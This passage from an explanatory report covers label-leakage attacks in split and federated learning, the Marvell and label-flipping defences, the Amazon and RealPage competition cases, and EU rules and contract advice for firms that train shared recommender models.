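where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of a purchase, $y$ is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of numbers from the platform, and $h$ is the advertiser's half of the network. The bracket is the same one that separates clicks from sampled negatives in a recommender.

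Because few people buy, the model gives nearly everyone a low probability of buying. If it gives two people a 10% chance each and only one of them buys, the errors are 0.9 for the buyer and 0.1 for the other. Li and colleagues found that the rest of the gradient formula is about the same size for buyers and non-buyers, so the buyer's gradient is roughly nine times as long. The platform can identify likely buyers by ranking people by gradient length.

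On real advertising data, this ranking had an AUC consistently above 0.9 during the first 500 training steps. The direction of the gradients was even more revealing, with AUCs that reached 1, because the two groups point in opposite directions. The direction test gave the attacker one known positive example to start from, but a real platform would only need to know that buyers are the smaller group. (The labels in this dataset were clicks on advertisements, although the researchers' main example is purchases.)

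In *ExPLoit*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021) tested their attack on real purchases, using records of ad clicks, about 10% of which led to a sale. The attack replaces the advertiser's half of the network and its labels with guesses, then adjusts both until they reproduce the gradients. It did about as well as ranking by gradient length, so the simpler method may be enough for a platform. But they measured accuracy, and always guessing "no purchase" would have been right about 90% of the time.

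Both attacks improved during training, unlike gradient-matching attacks on recommenders, which tend to get worse as the model converges. The gap in gradient length between buyers and non-buyers grows as the model predicts lower purchase probabilities for non-buyers. If it gives a typical buyer a 30% chance of buying and a typical non-buyer 5%, the errors are 0.7 and 0.05, a ratio of 14 to 1.

How much the platform gains from the attack depends on how it charges advertisers. In Li and colleagues' example, the advertiser pays for each purchase, so the platform must already know roughly how many purchases there were, and therefore the conversion rate. The attack also reveals who the buyers are. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) reports a proof that performance reports leak information in every advertising system, so protecting the gradients wouldn't stop every leak.

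### Protecting the labels

Secure aggregation doesn't help with split learning. To train its half of the network, the platform needs a separate gradient for each person, so the advertiser can't send only a sum.

Li and colleagues' main defence, Marvell, adds random noise to the gradients before the advertiser returns them. It puts extra noise along the line that separates the two groups and uses different amounts for each group. They prove a limit on how well any attack on one noisy gradient can do. If $D$ measures how different the two groups' noisy gradients are (it is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences) and is less than 4, then

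$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2} - \frac{D}{8}$$

A $D$ of 0.04, for example, limits the AUC to about 0.6.

On images of skin cancer, Marvell's strongest setting reduced the AUC of both attacks to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Ordinary noise worked much less well on these images, and even a large amount left the direction attack with an AUC above 0.9. On the advertising data, Marvell also usually leaked less than ordinary noise for the same prediction quality.

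The limit covers a single gradient, but the advertiser returns a new one for the same person on each pass through the data. Li and colleagues made five passes over their main advertising dataset. If the information from each pass were independent, $D$ would total 0.2 over the five passes and the limit would rise to about 0.7. They leave open whether a platform could use old gradients to gain this extra information.

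Kariyappa and Qureshi also describe an alternative in which the advertiser flips some labels at random and gives the platform the noisy list. If 10% of people bought and the advertiser flips a quarter of all labels, only one in four people listed as buyers bought anything. This method has a formal privacy guarantee, but the platform trains and owns the whole model.

*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on a different group of attacks, which guess labels from the numbers that the platform's half of the network produces. It found that these attacks work mainly when the labels match natural groups in the data, such as pictures of the same digit. The attacks did much worse when the researchers assigned labels that cut across those groups. Giving three more layers of the network to the company with the labels reduced the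 attacks to random guessing.

That defence probably wouldn't stop a platform from ranking people by gradient length. Li and colleagues found that labels still leaked from gradients at the platform's first layer, where the advertiser's part would begin if it covered nearly the whole network. Liu and colleagues also tested only images. The length and direction attacks handle only two possible labels, but *LEA* (2026) proposes an attack for two or more, which could in principle reveal which of several products a person bought.

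### What Amazon did with sellers' data

Two competition disputes, one involving Amazon and the other the software company RealPage, help show whether information about rivals' business is valuable. Neither involved federated learning, since Amazon already held its sellers' records and RealPage obtained data from landlords.

Like the coordinator in the example, Amazon runs a marketplace and competes with other sellers on it. The European Commission's decision in *Cases AT.40462* (2022) sets out its preliminary view that Amazon's retail business used sellers' non-public data to choose which products to start or stop selling, set prices, plan stock and find suppliers. Some of those suppliers were successful sellers on the marketplace. Amazon recruited hundreds of them a year for each of its sites, and they then stopped selling there directly.

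Amazon's automated systems typically used sales totals rather than individual sales, and some totals covered whole product categories. This suggests that category-level knowledge can help with real decisions. But Amazon's figures were exact and immediate, and it could also get them for single products. An attack that names the wrong category about one time in five would be much less useful.

In categories such as televisions and small appliances, Amazon typically made between 50% and 90% of the revenue while offering 2% to 15% of the products. These figures don't show how much the sellers' data contributed. The Commission was also concerned that Amazon favoured its own offers in other ways, including when choosing which offer shoppers see first.

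Amazon disagreed with the preliminary findings, and the Commission accepted binding commitments without ruling on whether Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data to compete with them, even in aggregated or anonymised form. EUbusiness reports that this commitment lasts five years and is monitored by an independent trustee. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also accepted commitments, in its *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023).

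The Commission's concerns didn't cover data that sellers could also see, such as Amazon's published bestseller lists. Shops in a federation could apply the same test to their updates by asking what a rival could learn from them that isn't already public.

### What RealPage's case adds

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on non-public information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains a proposed settlement that would stop the software from using such information to set rents.

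Under the proposed terms, RealPage could also train its models on non-public data only if the data were at least 12 months old, according to Mondaq. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* adds that the models couldn't estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.

These limits would apply even if no landlord saw another's records. A federation could therefore face similar limits without leaking anything, if its shared model steered competitors towards the same prices. Secure aggregation wouldn't help, because it hides each firm's contribution but doesn't change the model's output. The risk is smaller for a recommender that only ranks products than for one that also suggests discounts.

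The Department evidently thought the pooled data were valuable. Hogan Lovells quotes the Department's view that RealPage's "data and scale advantage is significant" and makes it harder for other software companies to compete. A federal court also approved settlements in a separate private case, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, but these are weaker evidence of the data's value. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling companies deny wrongdoing and both sides wanted to avoid further litigation. The settlement sum therefore doesn't measure what the data were worth.

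Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is still pressing its own case.

### Which rules would apply to a federation

EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. According to the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies can break this rule by exchanging sensitive information indirectly, for example through a common supplier or a shared algorithm. The risk is lower if the information is old, public, or combined so that nobody can easily tell which company it came from.

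A readable update from a named shop doesn't meet that last condition if a competitor can infer the shop's sales from it. For data pools, the guidelines recommend that each company see only its own information and the combined result. This protects little when the pool has two members, because each can subtract its own contribution from the combined result to find the other's. The guidelines also suggest having an independent third party manage the pool under strict confidentiality rules.

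The EU's Digital Markets Act sets a stricter rule for *gatekeepers*, the large platforms that the Commission designates, including Amazon. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data from its business users to compete with them. The ban expressly covers aggregated data and data that a platform can infer from those users' commercial activities, so it probably applies even if a gatekeeper works out a shop's top category from the shop's updates instead of reading it in a sales log. Digital Watch's *Amazon made public commitments to change behaviours concerning non-public seller data* describes Amazon's commitments as early compliance with the act.

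However, the act doesn't bind the many smaller marketplaces that aren't gatekeepers. It also covers only data that business users generate through the designated service or through services offered with it, so it might not cover a federation that a gatekeeper ran as a separate business.

Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US law has a similar test. A shop that sends unprotected updates to a competitor might struggle to show that it took such steps, especially now that researchers have published attacks on these updates.

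The directive also allows a company to study something it lawfully possesses, unless it has a legal duty not to. A coordinator might argue that this lets it analyse the updates it receives. Members can weaken that argument by forbidding such analysis in the contract.

### When pooling helps smaller firms

A small shop that refuses to join any federation keeps its data private but may lose customers to a large retailer with better recommendations. Ten shops with 4,000 sales records each have a combined 40,000, while a large retailer may have millions. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (2020) studies this kind of cooperation, in which competitors can benefit from building a model together even though they will later use it to compete with one another.

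Firms might still hesitate to improve a model that their rivals also use. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024) finds, in a theoretical analysis, that competing firms do best by contributing all their information, even if others contribute less. That result is about sharing the benefits of a better model, but a firm also has to consider what a rival might learn from its updates.

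Members also lose an advantage over one another if they all end up with the same recommender. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of a market with a few competitors, in which adapting the shared model to each firm's own service could increase the firms' revenues and benefit society as a whole. Such adaptation also fits the usual design of a federated recommender, since each shop can keep its user embeddings and add private layers.

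The benefits of pooling are a good reason to train together, and firms can get them without giving readable updates to a competitor. If three small shops hire an independent coordinator, they can get the same shared model as they would from a marketplace that competes with them.

### Choosing a coordinator and writing the contract

| Coordinator | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace that also sells | It already has the systems and the customers | It can use what it infers against the members |
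| A software supplier | It doesn't sell the same goods | It may also work for the members' rivals |
| A company the members own together | The members control it | Its staff may pass information between the owners |
| An independent trustee | It has no stake in the market | It costs money, and an intruder could still steal updates |
| None, with members exchanging updates directly | Nobody has to trust a central party | Every recipient can analyse another member's update |

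A neutral coordinator is the safest choice for most groups of competitors, but it should still receive only masked updates. The overhead of masking is much less of a problem for companies than for phones. A table of 100,000 products with 64 numbers each is about 26 megabytes, which a company can easily send. But collusion is a bigger risk in a group of only three shops than in a larger one.

When a platform and an advertiser use split learning, noise and a limit on the number of passes are more useful than masking, which doesn't suit this setup. The advertiser must add the noise before the gradients leave its own systems, so it should decline if the platform offers to protect the labels.

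The contract should make updates, training counts and anything inferred from them confidential. A basic clause might read: "The coordinator will use updates only to compute the shared model, will not try to infer any member's sales or customers, and will delete each update after adding it to the total." Members could also agree to train only on older sales, though this would make the recommender slower to reflect new trends.

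A written promise needs technical controls to enforce it. Amazon's internal policy allowed employees to use confidential information only as their jobs required, but the Commission found that everyone in Amazon's retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the system containing individual sellers' data. Members of a federation should therefore ask an outside auditor to check who can open an update and whether the coordinator deletes it. They should also reserve the right to leave, and to have any stored updates deleted, if a competitor buys the coordinator.
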